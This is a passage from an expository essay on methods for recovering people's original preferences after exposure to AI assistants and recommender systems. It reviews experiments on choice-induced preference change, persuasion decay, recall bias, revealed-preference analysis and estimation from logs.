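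Measuring both groups before and after exposure can also show whether the assistant moved everyone a little or some people a lot. Suppose each answer has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and everyone's taste drifts up by 0.1 during the trial. Unexposed readers' answers then rise by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.42 because each rise includes the errors in two answers. If the assistant moved everyone by 0.3, exposed readers' answers rise by 0.4 on average, with the same standard deviation. If it moved three in ten readers by 1.0 and the rest not at all, the average rise is still 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.62. A hundred readers in each group are enough to tell these cases apart.

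Suppose the assistant did move three in ten readers, and that which readers moved was unrelated to the errors in their answers. Then a reader whose answers rose by 1.1 has an 87% chance of having been moved, while one whose answers fell by 0.2 almost certainly was not. For the second reader, subtracting the drift of 0.1 from the later answer gives another measurement of the baseline, and averaging the two measurements cuts the standard error from 0.3 to 0.21.

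But if a reader's answers rose by 0.6, halfway between the two cases, the chance that the assistant moved them is still three in ten, the same as the group results already showed. Asking more questions before exposure would leave fewer readers in this position, but a larger comparison group would not help them.

### Keeping the comparison group unexposed

All of this assumes that the assistant does not affect the comparison group, which is hard to guarantee when people talk to each other. If exposed readers forwarded economics articles to friends in the comparison group and raised its average from 0.2 to 0.3, the analyst would underestimate the assistant's influence as 0.2 instead of 0.3.

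AI-written text can reach people who never use an assistant, such as those who read it under a friend's name. In the study of British adults, researchers gave participants an AI-written paragraph based on their own rating, reasons or writing, and asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited it only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor, so anyone they shared it with would be reading mostly the AI's words.

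One remedy is to randomise whole offices, schools or circles of friends, so that most forwarded articles stay among exposed people. This takes more participants, because people in the same circle tend to have similar tastes. If each circle has 20 members whose tastes have a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 2.9 times as many people for the same precision.

People with no previous exposure to AI are becoming scarce. Volunteers who join the control group of a new experiment may have used AI assistants for years. Their "before" answers then already include the effects of that use, and the experiment measures only the effect of one more session. People who have never used an assistant are not a good substitute, because they probably differ from users in other ways too.

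A company can still delay a new product for a random selection of customers and measure everyone's tastes before the launch. It can also study topics that earlier assistants rarely covered. Switching off an existing assistant for random users is useful too, but it shows how people change after exposure, and those users can't stand in for people who were never exposed. Nobody can now add to the surveys and diaries from before people had AI assistants, so those records will become more valuable.

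### Choices that only seem to change a taste

Even with good early measurements, sorting people by what they later chose can mislead an analyst. Suppose a reader rates gardening and economics equally, accepts the assistant's suggestion of a gardening article, and later rates gardening higher. The article may have changed the reader's taste, or the reader may have accepted it because they already liked gardening slightly more than their first rating showed.

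Psychologists have argued over this problem in free-choice experiments, which began with Brehm in 1956. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls, which researchers call "spreading". For decades they treated it as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

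Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed why that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a child gives an apple, a banana and a cherry the same rating but has a slight order of preference among them. If the child picks the apple over the banana, three of the six possible orders remain: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The cherry comes before the banana in two of the three. So if the child next chooses between the banana and the cherry, we should expect them to pick the banana about a third of the time, even though no preference has changed.

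An earlier experiment followed this procedure with four-year-olds and stickers. The children picked the sticker they had previously rejected 37% of the time, which is close to the one third that fixed preferences would produce. The researchers expected 50% if rejecting a sticker had no effect on how much the children liked it, so they took the lower figure as a sign that rejecting it had made them like it less.

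Chen and Risen then tested the argument by changing the order of events. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places for students who had already chosen, and by 1.75 places for those who had not. A later choice can't cause an earlier change, so most of the apparent effect came from what the choice revealed. In a second study, 100 students made a single choice and expected to receive the print they picked. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places for students who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 places for those who chose after it, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

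They also claimed to prove that the standard experiment always produces positive spreading when preferences stay fixed. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, disproved this theorem with a model that satisfies all its assumptions. One item has a true rating of 1, 2 or 3, and the other has a true rating of 2, 3 or 4, with each value equally likely. Suppose a person's stated rating is one point too low 20% of the time and one point too high 20% of the time, and that they choose the item they truly prefer 90% of the time.

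Suppose this person first rates the items 0 and 2. The lower item's true rating must be 1, and the higher item's must be 2 or 3, so the true gap averages 1.25 instead of 2. The rated gap will therefore shrink by 0.75 on average when the person rates the items again. This shrinkage counts as negative spreading if the person chose the higher-rated item, which happens nine times in ten, and as positive spreading otherwise. The average spreading is therefore −0.6, although the person's preferences never changed.

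The theorem does hold when the first ratings are equal, because then there is no exaggerated gap to shrink. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated that case with fixed preferences and found that chosen items rose and rejected items fell, just as in the real experiments. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the standard design is flawed but argue that the old results are still informative, because error alone would not produce positive spreading so consistently.

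Experiments that correct the flaw still find an effect, but a smaller one. Izuma and Murayama combined four early ones and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected experiments with 2,191 participants. It found an effect of 0.40, with a 95% range of 0.32 to 0.49, and no evidence that unpublished negative results explained it.

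Choosing therefore does change preferences, which is a problem for anyone who measures a baseline by asking people to choose. The effect is numerically larger than the 0.22 shift from the writing assistant, but the two figures measure different things, and free-choice experiments usually offer close choices, where an effect is easiest to produce. Still, it seems safer to ask new readers to rate topics separately than to make them pick between two they like about equally.

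In the 2023 writing experiment, people accepted more suggestions when the assistant probably shared their views. Comparing people who accepted suggestions with people who refused them would therefore count existing opinions as influence. Analysts can avoid this by comparing everyone who was given the assistant with everyone who wasn't.

To learn what accepting a suggestion does, a company can use Chen and Risen's method. The company asks all readers to rate their tastes twice, and offers the gardening article to a random half of them between the two ratings and to the rest after the second. If the readers who accept the article after the second rating show the same rise between ratings as those who accepted it before, the article did not cause the rise.

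## Recovering the baseline after exposure

Most people who use an AI assistant never answered questions about their preferences beforehand, and nobody kept a comparison group for them. An analyst can still stop the exposure and see where their preferences settle, ask them what they used to want, or vary the assistant's suggestions and study the people whose choices stay the same.

### Pausing the assistant

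Medical researchers use pauses in crossover trials, where each patient takes two treatments in random order. They leave a wash-out period without treatment between the two, so that the first drug has left the body before they measure the effect of the second. If the body clears half of the remaining drug each day, about 3% is left after five days. The design suits lasting conditions such as high blood pressure, which return when patients stop taking the drug, but not treatments that cure people, because cured patients don't go back to their starting condition.

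A pause therefore recovers a reader's baseline only if the assistant's influence fades and the baseline doesn't. In the running model, both fade. Without the bank job, the earlier reader who started at −0.4 and saw a year of economics has a taste of 0.60 when the assistant stops. Their taste falls to 0.17 over the next year and gradually approaches zero, as it would for a reader who started anywhere else.

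The result changes if people have a lasting pull towards their starting taste, as in Lanzetti and colleagues' model. One version is

$$x_{t+1} = x_0 + a\,(x_t - x_0) + b\,u_t.$$

The same reader now reaches 0.32 after a year of economics. During the pause their taste falls to −0.02 after six months, −0.20 after twelve and −0.34 after twenty-four. The analyst can estimate the resting point from the first twelve months. The fall in the second six months is 53% of the fall in the first six. If each later six-month fall is 53% of the one before, the remaining falls add up to 0.20, which puts the resting point at −0.40.

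Pausing many readers' exposure to the AI system can partly check whether something pulls them all toward the same taste. If they all end up with the same taste, we can't use the pause to learn what each of them liked before exposure.

Even a perfect pause gives the baseline only for people whose lives otherwise stay much the same. If the reader takes the bank job during the pause, and it adds 0.05 to their taste every month, they will settle at 0.10, where natural drift would have taken them, instead of −0.40.

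### Switching off X's feed algorithm

A pause can also fail because the exposure doesn't really stop. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of the social network X to use one of two randomly assigned feeds for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. The algorithmic feed selects and orders posts for each user, while the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first.

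Before the experiment began, 24% of participants used the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on made their views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, compared with staying on the chronological feed. The other 76% already used the algorithm, and switching it off changed the same measure by only 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. An analyst who saw only the second result might conclude that the algorithm had never influenced anyone.

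Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and users who switched it on began to follow more of these activists. As a result, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts, so they still saw much of the content it had led them to.

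The reader of economics articles could have the same problem. Suppose that during the year they subscribed to several economics newsletters, which keep their average exposure at 0.6 after the assistant stops. With the pull towards −0.4, their taste falls from 0.32 to 0.20 and stays there. The newsletters keep it at that level, although it looks like a settled preference. A proper pause would have to stop the newsletters too, although the reader might have found some of them without the assistant.

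The experiment doesn't prove that the algorithm's influence is permanent. Users had chosen their own starting feeds, and people who bother to choose the chronological one may react differently to a change. Gauthier and colleagues found that the results held after adjusting for differences such as age and education, but they could not rule out differences in personality. They also didn't turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

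Seven weeks may also be too short to detect fading. If 90% of an influence remains after each month, only about 16% fades in seven weeks. For an influence of 0.12 standard deviations, that is a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations, which would be too small for this experiment to detect.

### How long persuasion by chatbots lasts

Persuasion experiments measure fading more directly, because they can compare persuaded people with a control group both immediately and later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued for political positions in conversations with British adults, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that five to ten months after people had talked to several newer models, the effect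 had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9.

Other experiments found both faster and slower fading. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot gave some participants a favourable account of social media and others a balanced one, and 60% of the difference between the groups remained after three weeks. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after talking to a chatbot for five minutes about how Republicans think, but most of this warmth had gone within a week. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no fading two weeks after an AI guided people through reflection on their own thinking.

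| Experiment | People | Delay | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Contact with AI* | 1,104 | 1 week | Less than half |
| *General Intellectual Humility* | 400 | 2 weeks | All |
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 2,504 | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | From a study of 29,560 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 2,782 | 5–10 months, median 10 | 14% |

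These figures don't fit the constant rate of fading that the running model assumes. If 39% of an effect remains after one month, a constant rate would leave less than 0.01% after ten. The long follow-up found 14%, and the low end of its margin of error is still about 3%. The two studies used different AI models and different people, but the gap is so large that part of the influence probably fades quickly while another part hardly fades. An analyst who sees a reader's taste level off a few months into a pause could easily mistake the lasting influence for part of the baseline.

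All of these results come from one or two conversations, and the effects of a year of daily use may fade differently. Daily use may also have less influence than the experiments imply. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Four in ten never encountered the argument.

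An assistant has little chance to influence a person's view on a subject it rarely gets to raise, so their present view may be a reasonable estimate of their baseline, even without a pause in use. That reasoning doesn't extend to a recommender that selects most of what someone reads.

### Asking people what they used to want

Asking people what they used to want is much quicker than a pause, but people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were. Goethals and Reckman showed this in 1973 with high school students who had given their opinions on bussing for racial integration. The students then discussed it in groups that shared their opinion, except for one planted member who argued the opposite. They moved towards the planted member's position, and afterwards recalled their original opinions as more like their new ones than like the ones they had first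 reported.

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) measured the size of the error in two experiments with 128 and 117 students. The students rated from 1 to 9 how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and only those with a strong view either way took part. Six to eleven weeks later, they read a text that argued for one side, rated their belief again, and tried to recall their first rating. In this table, 1 is the most extreme form of the student's original view and 9 is the opposite extreme.

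| | First answer | Answer after reading | Recalled first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Among students who read an opposing text, the average recollection was 75% of the way from the old belief to the new one in both experiments. This probably overstates the bias, because people selected for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time anyway. Even students who read a supporting text moved their answers slightly towards the middle. Subtracting their changes from those of the other group reduces the figure to about two thirds.

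Students who remembered the text better did not recall their original beliefs any better, so paying close attention to what an assistant says may not help a user remember what they thought before.

Studies outside the laboratory found the same bias. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 Americans through the 2016 election. Those who had changed their opinion of a candidate remembered their earlier opinion as closer to their current one than it had been, and were largely unaware of the error. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, research on Trump's victory and on Ireland's repeal of its abortion law found that the more people's feelings had changed, the less accurately they remembered their initial ones. Memory is therefore most reliable for people the assistant did not influence, and an analyst can't tell from the answers who those people are.

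The direction of the error is still useful. If a group of readers remember liking economics less than they do now, they probably liked it even less than they remember. Correcting for the size of the error is riskier. If a recollection $r$ lies a share $m$ of the way from the baseline to the present taste $x$, then

$$x_0 = \frac{r - m\,x}{1 - m}.$$

Suppose a reader's taste is now 0.8 and they recall it as 0.5 before exposure. With $m = 0.75$, the baseline is −0.40, a clear preference for sport. With $m = 0.65$, it is −0.06, close to indifference. Nobody knows $m$ precisely enough to tell which baseline is correct for an individual reader.

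How the analyst asks can also affect what people recall. Wolfe and Williams describe a theory by Ross (1989), in which people recall a past attitude by starting from their present one and asking whether they have probably changed. Most people assume they haven't. But if the analyst first says that the assistant has probably influenced them, they might recall more change than there was.

The analyst also should not show people an estimate of their old preferences before asking. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues found that giving people false beliefs about their earlier attitudes can change their present ones (*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, 2018). Showing someone a wrong estimate could therefore partly create the preference it describes.

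When a preference has changed, dated documents are more reliable than memory, because an old email or diary entry doesn't change when its author's opinions do. The document must predate the first exposure, address the same question, and have a date that later editing can't alter. What people wrote for an audience may not be what they wanted, and a document that never mentions a topic doesn't show that its author was indifferent to it. Someone other than the author should judge what the document shows, since authors may read their present views into their old words.

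Documents can also help with topics they don't cover. If a reader's old emails show what they thought about five subjects, the analyst can ask the reader to recall those earlier views and see how far the recalled views have shifted toward the reader's present ones. That gives a rough value of $m$ for this reader, which the analyst can try on subjects the emails don't mention.

### Varying what the assistant suggests

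People who choose the same thing whatever the assistant suggests reveal a preference that doesn't depend on the suggestion. Economists have a method for studying these "consistent" choosers even when each person makes only one choice. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed it for defaults and other features of a decision that affect what people choose but not what they want. For a choice between A and B, it makes four assumptions:

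- Which option a person prefers doesn't depend on which one the assistant suggests.
- The suggestion is unrelated to the person, as when a coin toss decides it.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under either suggestion prefers that option.
- A suggestion never puts anyone off the option it recommends.

Suppose 70% of people choose A when the assistant suggests A, and 40% choose A when it suggests B. Anyone who picks A against a suggestion of B would also have picked it with encouragement, so 40% always choose A. By the same reasoning, the 30% who pick B against a suggestion of A always choose B. The remaining 30% follow the suggestion. Among consistent choosers, the share who prefer A is

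$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.30} = 57\%.$$

The followers' preferences are unknown, so the share of the population that prefers A could be anywhere from 40%, if all the followers prefer B, to 70%, if they all prefer A. The data can't narrow this range without a further assumption.

The method also gives some information about individuals. A person who rejects the assistant's suggestion has revealed a preference. Someone who accepts a suggestion of A may not have, because 30 of every 70 people who accept it would have accepted B if the assistant had suggested that instead.

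Contrarians, who choose whatever the assistant doesn't suggest, would break the fourth assumption. The same data could come from a population in which 30% always choose A, 20% always choose B, 40% follow the suggestion and 10% are contrarians. The share of consistent choosers who prefer A would then be 60% instead of 57%. With no limit on the number of contrarians, Goldin and Reck's formulas imply only that between 10% and 100% of the whole population prefers A. Showing some people both suggestions on different days would reveal whether contrarians are common, though the first suggestion might affect the second choice.

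People who follow a default can have different preferences from everyone else, as Goldin and Reck's pension data show. They compared employees who had to opt in to a company pension plan with employees whom the company enrolled unless they opted out. A sizable majority of the consistent employees, those who would make the same choice under either default, preferred to enrol. But sensitivity to the default was strongly related to wanting the pension, so the consistent employees were not typical of the workforce. People likely to leave the company within two years were especially likely to prefer not to enrol.

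One remedy is to compare followers only with consistent choosers who resemble them. Suppose the 70% and 40% above are averages over two groups of equal size.

| | Choose A when the AI suggests A | Choose A when it suggests B | Consistent choosers who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| New users | 60% | 10% | 20% |

Half of the new users follow the suggestion, compared with a tenth of the experienced ones, so new users are underrepresented among the consistent choosers. If followers have the same preferences as consistent choosers in their own group, 49% of the population prefers A (the average of 78% and 20%), not a majority as the earlier figure of 57% suggested.

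Another remedy is to change how easily people follow suggestions without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck propose varying time pressure. Suppose the original figures come from people in a hurry, and that with more time 65% choose A when the assistant suggests it and 50% when it doesn't. The share who always choose A has risen from 40% to 50%, and the share who always choose B from 30% to 35%. So two thirds of the people who stopped following the suggestion preferred A, and the share of the population that prefers A must now be between 50% and 65%, a narrower range than before.

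However, all of this recovers what people want now. Suppose half of those who always choose A acquired that taste from the assistant's suggestions last year. They now choose A whatever it suggests, so they count as consistent, and the figures of 70% and 40% are the same as if they had always preferred A. Choosing today's suggestion by coin toss removes its effect, but not the effect of last year's suggestions on their preferences. Goldin and Reck similarly warn that if a bias affects a person's choices equally under both suggestions, the method treats the biased choice as the person's true preference.

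Varied suggestions are still useful alongside a pause, because they help distinguish what readers want from what they choose only because the assistant suggested it. Suppose 40% of readers choose economics when the assistant suggests something else before a six-month pause, and only 25% do so afterwards. At least 15% of readers no longer choose economics over the assistant's suggestion, and if nothing else changed, the assistant had probably been sustaining their taste for it. If the share is still 40% after the pause, the taste may predate the assistant, or it may be a lasting effect of the assistant's influence.

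## Estimating the baseline from logs with a model

If an analyst has only a log, with no early survey, comparison group or pause in exposure, they can still estimate a baseline by assuming what the missing data would have shown, such as how readily people accept suggestions. The estimate depends on these assumptions, and the log can test only some of them.

### Removing feedback from one snapshot

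In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016) try to recover users' original ratings from a single table of their current ratings, with no dates and no record of what the system recommended. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any rating in the table could be the user's own or the result of a recommendation.

They begin with a feedback equation:

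$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + H \odot (R_{\text{obs}}\,S).$$

Each table $R$ has a row for every user and a column for every item. $S$ contains the similarity between items, based on how alike users' ratings of them are, so $R_{\text{obs}}S$ contains the ratings the system predicts. $H$ has a 1 wherever a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The observed ratings are therefore the original ratings plus those the system caused, which affect its later predictions.

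Finding out $H$ would mean interviewing the users, so Sinha and colleagues replace it with assumptions:

1. The system works as the equation describes, by recommending items similar to those a user already rates highly.
2. Every user accepts every recommendation with the same probability in a given round.
3. Feedback roughly preserves each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings.
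4. Each further round of feedback matters less than the one before, by a constant factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
5. Feedback is weak enough for the effects of all the rounds to add up to a finite total.

After subtracting each user's average and rescaling each item, these assumptions give

$$\hat R_{\text{obs}} = \hat R_{\text{true}}\,(I + \alpha M + \alpha^2M^2 + \dots) = \hat R_{\text{true}}\,(I - \alpha M)^{-1}, \qquad M = \hat R_{\text{true}}^{\top}\hat R_{\text{true}}.$$

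A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits a table like this into separate patterns of taste. One pattern might be a preference for economics over sport, and another a preference for long articles over short ones. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures its strength in the table. Under the assumptions, feedback changes these strengths but leaves the patterns alone. A pattern with observed strength $\sigma_{\text{obs}}$ originally had strength

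$$\sigma_{\text{true}} = \frac{-1}{2\alpha\,\sigma_{\text{obs}}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha}}.$$

Suppose the economics pattern has an observed strength of 3 and the length pattern has 1.

| Feedback strength $\alpha$ | Original strength, economics pattern | Original strength, length pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
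| 1 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1.4 |

Feedback strengthens the dominant pattern most, so removing the feedback brings the two patterns closer together. But the analyst can't work out $\alpha$ from the snapshot and has to supply it, because every value between 0 and 1 gives a set of original ratings that would have produced exactly the same observed table.

The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse a conclusion about one person. Suppose a reader's rating of a long sports article combines −0.1 of the economics pattern with 0.2 of the length pattern. The observed rating is −0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = −0.1, below the reader's average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the estimated original rating is −0.11 + 0.15 = 0.04, slightly above average, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is still slightly below.

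Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 simulated users and 100 items. A simulated recommender made suggestions for ten rounds, and users accepted some of them. The method was good at identifying which ratings came from recommendations, and its overall score rose in line with the true effect. This result is more impressive because the simulated recommender didn't follow the simplified equation exactly. However, detecting which ratings the system caused is easier than recovering what users would otherwise have thought of those items.

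They then applied the method to real ratings, using $\alpha = 1$ throughout because that value separates affected from unaffected ratings most sharply. The scores give the share of ratings the method marks as affected by feedback.

| Ratings | Share marked as affected |
|---|---|
| Jester, jokes, no recommender (two datasets) | 4% and 5% |
| MusicLab, songs, without download counts | 11% |
| Fine Foods | 12% |
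| MusicLab, songs, with download counts | 15% |
| Netflix | 27% |
| MovieLens, films (three datasets, smallest to largest) | 28%, 30% and 38% |

The order is sensible. The Jester scores also show how often the method gives false alarms, since that site had no recommender. MusicLab had no recommender of the assumed type either, so a score of 12% for Fine Foods is weak evidence that a recommender affected its ratings. Sinha and colleagues suggest that Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because its recommendations matched users' real tastes better. Netflix may also have affected its users less, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

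The method has a more basic limit as a way to recover a baseline, because its equation keeps the original preferences fixed while the system adds ratings. It therefore cannot represent a reader who acquires a lasting taste for economics. The "true" ratings also include the effects of advertisements and friends. Sinha and colleagues call these ratings a "convenient fiction", useful for studying how strongly feedback has affected a set of ratings.

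### Learning how preferences change from logs

A log that records what people saw, what they chose and in what order supports a less restrictive method. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* trains a neural network on such logs and lets it learn how preferences change, without assuming an equation like the running model. The method does assume a choice model. The network learns in three steps:

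1. It takes a user's history and produces a distribution over what the user might prefer now.
2. The choice model turns that distribution into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next selection.
3. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices in the log.

To forecast preferences under a different recommender, the researchers first let that recommender make a selection. They then draw a simulated user choice, add both the selection and the choice to the history, and repeat.

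Estimating the baseline takes a second network, which learns to predict a user's first choice from the later ones. This gives a distribution over the starting preference $u_0$. The researchers then use Bayes' rule to add the evidence from the first choice itself:

$$P(u_0 \mid \text{all choices}) \propto P(\text{first choice} \mid u_0)\; P(u_0 \mid \text{later choices}).$$

A third network takes this estimate and predicts how the same person's preferences would have developed under another recommender.

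Random recommendations stand in for having no system. They remove steering by the recommender, but readers still see articles that can influence them. If 60% of the available articles are about sport and 40% about economics, random suggestions have an average position of −0.2. In world B of the running model, where influence is 0.9 and persistence is 0.5, they would gradually pull the average reader's position to −0.36, whereas the position of a reader who saw nothing would approach zero.

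The researchers tested all this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. Each preference is a direction on a circle, and most users start near 130°. A user with preference $u$ picks item $x$ from a selection $s$ with probability

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\,e^{\beta\,x^{\top}u},$$

so both the item's share of the selection and its fit with the user's preference matter. A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. It has peaks at 80° and 270°, and the one at 270° is four times as high. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy. A system rewarded for engagement therefore has a reason to move people towards 270°, where they are most predictable.

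The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training. The first two networks estimated current and starting preferences nearly as well as an ideal calculation given the exact model of how users change. Predictions of what would have happened under another recommender were somewhat worse. Moderate errors in the choice model made the results only slightly worse, but larger errors had a greater effect.

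The researchers then compared a recommender trained only for engagement with one also rewarded for satisfying users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The table shows how well each system's content satisfied the three sets of preferences, alongside the learned model's estimates, which it made without access to users' true preferences.

| Preferences used to judge | Engagement only, true | Penalised, true | Engagement only, estimated | Penalised, estimated |
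|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.58 | 5.42 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.28 | 5.57 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.05 | 3.88 |

The engagement system looks better when judged by users' current preferences. The penalised system does well by their initial preferences, whereas the engagement system is close to worthless. The penalty also worked when both systems trained entirely on users simulated by the learned model. The true score on initial preferences was then −1.24 without the penalty and 5.61 with it.

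The learned model overestimated both values, giving 1.28 instead of −0.08 and 2.05 instead of −1.09. A company relying on it would have thought that the engagement system still served people's original preferences a little. The model did rank the two systems correctly on both measures, so I would trust it more to compare recommenders than to measure what any one system has done to its users.

The logs were also unusually informative because the recommender did not respond to the user. In half of the histories, it picked each selection at random. In the other half, it showed all content equally 80% of the time and made a random selection otherwise. The data therefore resembled a randomised experiment much more than the log of a working assistant. If every exposure had followed the user's taste under one fixed rule, the network could have fitted the data equally well by assuming weak or strong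 influence. The paper notes that different beliefs about preferences can predict identical choices. It reports no such problem in its simulation and attributes this to the particular form it allowed those beliefs to take.

A simulation can show that a method works when its assumptions hold and can expose mistakes like the 1.28, but it can't show that real people choose and change as the simulated users do. The researchers expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly because people's beliefs about the world change too, and think learning how preferences change could take far more data.

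There still seems to be no published study that checks estimates from logs against what real users originally wanted. *MEMOIR* (2026) finds that changes over time in what Amazon reviewers buy and rate are common, but it has no record of what the reviewers wanted before they saw any recommendations. Researchers could have made the comparison with the news app that Park audited if the app had kept users' sign-up answers.

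Companies may have little commercial reason to estimate a person's initial preferences. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a model in which people move towards content they already lean towards and reject content they don't. The paper gives conditions under which reactions to recommendations reveal a person's initial preferences. But in this model, a system that aims to keep someone engaged only needs to know which side they lean towards, and can then keep recommending any item on that side. The paper's method for leaving preferences approximately unchanged requires knowing the initial preferences.

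### When the record begins partway through

Heckman's distinction between lasting differences among people and the effects of their own past choices is harder to apply when the record starts partway through someone's history. A shopper who buys the same brand throughout a two-year record may simply like it, or may have formed a habit by buying it before the record began. The first recorded choice already reflects both the shopper's tastes and any earlier habit. Economists call this the initial-conditions problem.

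Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, show how much this matters. In their model, the value of brand $j$ to a shopper on trip $t$ is

$$\beta_j - c\,p_{jt} + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t = j\} + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the shopper's lasting taste for the brand, $p_{jt}$ is its price, $c$ is sensitivity to price and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is random variation. The brand the shopper last bought is $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is the extra value it has just because they bought it last time. These tastes and effects can differ between shoppers. The record doesn't include purchases made before it began, so the analyst must assume something about the first $s_t$.

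They used records of 429 Denver households that each bought margarine about 17 times between 1993 and 1995. They also simulated 2,000 households across 30 shopping trips, with a true average $\gamma$ of 1.

| Assumption about the start of the record | Average $\gamma$, real households | Average $\gamma$, simulation (truth is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had a habit yet | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| The first recorded habit had nothing to do with taste | 3.10 | 3.04 |
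| Habits had already settled into their long-run pattern | 1.14 | 1.07 |

For a household with the average $\gamma$, having bought a brand last time multiplies the odds of choosing it over another by 1.9, 22 or 3.1, depending on what the analyst assumes about habits at the start, even though the purchases are the same. The analyst attributes too much repetition to taste by assuming that nobody had a habit at the start, and too much to habit by treating the first recorded habit as chance.

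Lengthening the record helps only slowly, because people who never switch brands provide little evidence about why they stay. In the simulation, 45% of households kept the same habit for all 30 trips. With 100 purchases per household, which would take well over a decade to collect, the two faulty assumptions gave 0.96 and 1.06.

The correction calculates how often a person with given tastes would have each habit in the long run, then draws the first habit from those probabilities. This assumes that habits have settled, which is reasonable for margarine because people had bought it for decades. The correction would be hard to justify for someone who started using an assistant last month, because they are still far from any long-run pattern. The model also treats $\beta_j$ as fixed. If an assistant had changed a shopper's lasting taste before the record began, the model would count the new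 taste as one the shopper had always had.

Even the corrected estimate may mismeasure the effect of habit. Levine and Seiler (2022), in *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice*, tested the same kind of model using hurricanes. When a storm approaches, people rush to buy bottled water, popular brands probably sell out, and some shoppers have to take another brand. If buying a brand creates a habit, some of these shoppers should keep buying the new brand afterwards.

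Households went back to their earlier brands after the hurricanes. In the week of the hurricane, the share of purchases that repeated a household's earlier brand fell by 7.1 percentage points compared with similar unaffected households. In the next four weeks, it was 1.0 point higher than expected, with a 95% range from 1.0 point lower to 3.3 points higher. When Levine and Seiler fitted Simonov and colleagues' model to ordinary bottled-water purchases, it gave an average $\gamma$ of 1.23, which implies a habit strong enough to keep the share 4.6 points lower in those four weeks, a drop that did not appear after the hurricanes.

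Levine and Seiler suspect that the model relied on price discounts, which may coincide with advertising or better shelf space that lasts longer than the discount. The model may also have represented differences in taste too simply. Their own test is limited because they inferred the shortages from the surge in demand and fitted the model to different households. The test also concerns one forced purchase, so it doesn't show that a year of daily suggestions would leave tastes unchanged.

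### Why good predictions don't validate a baseline

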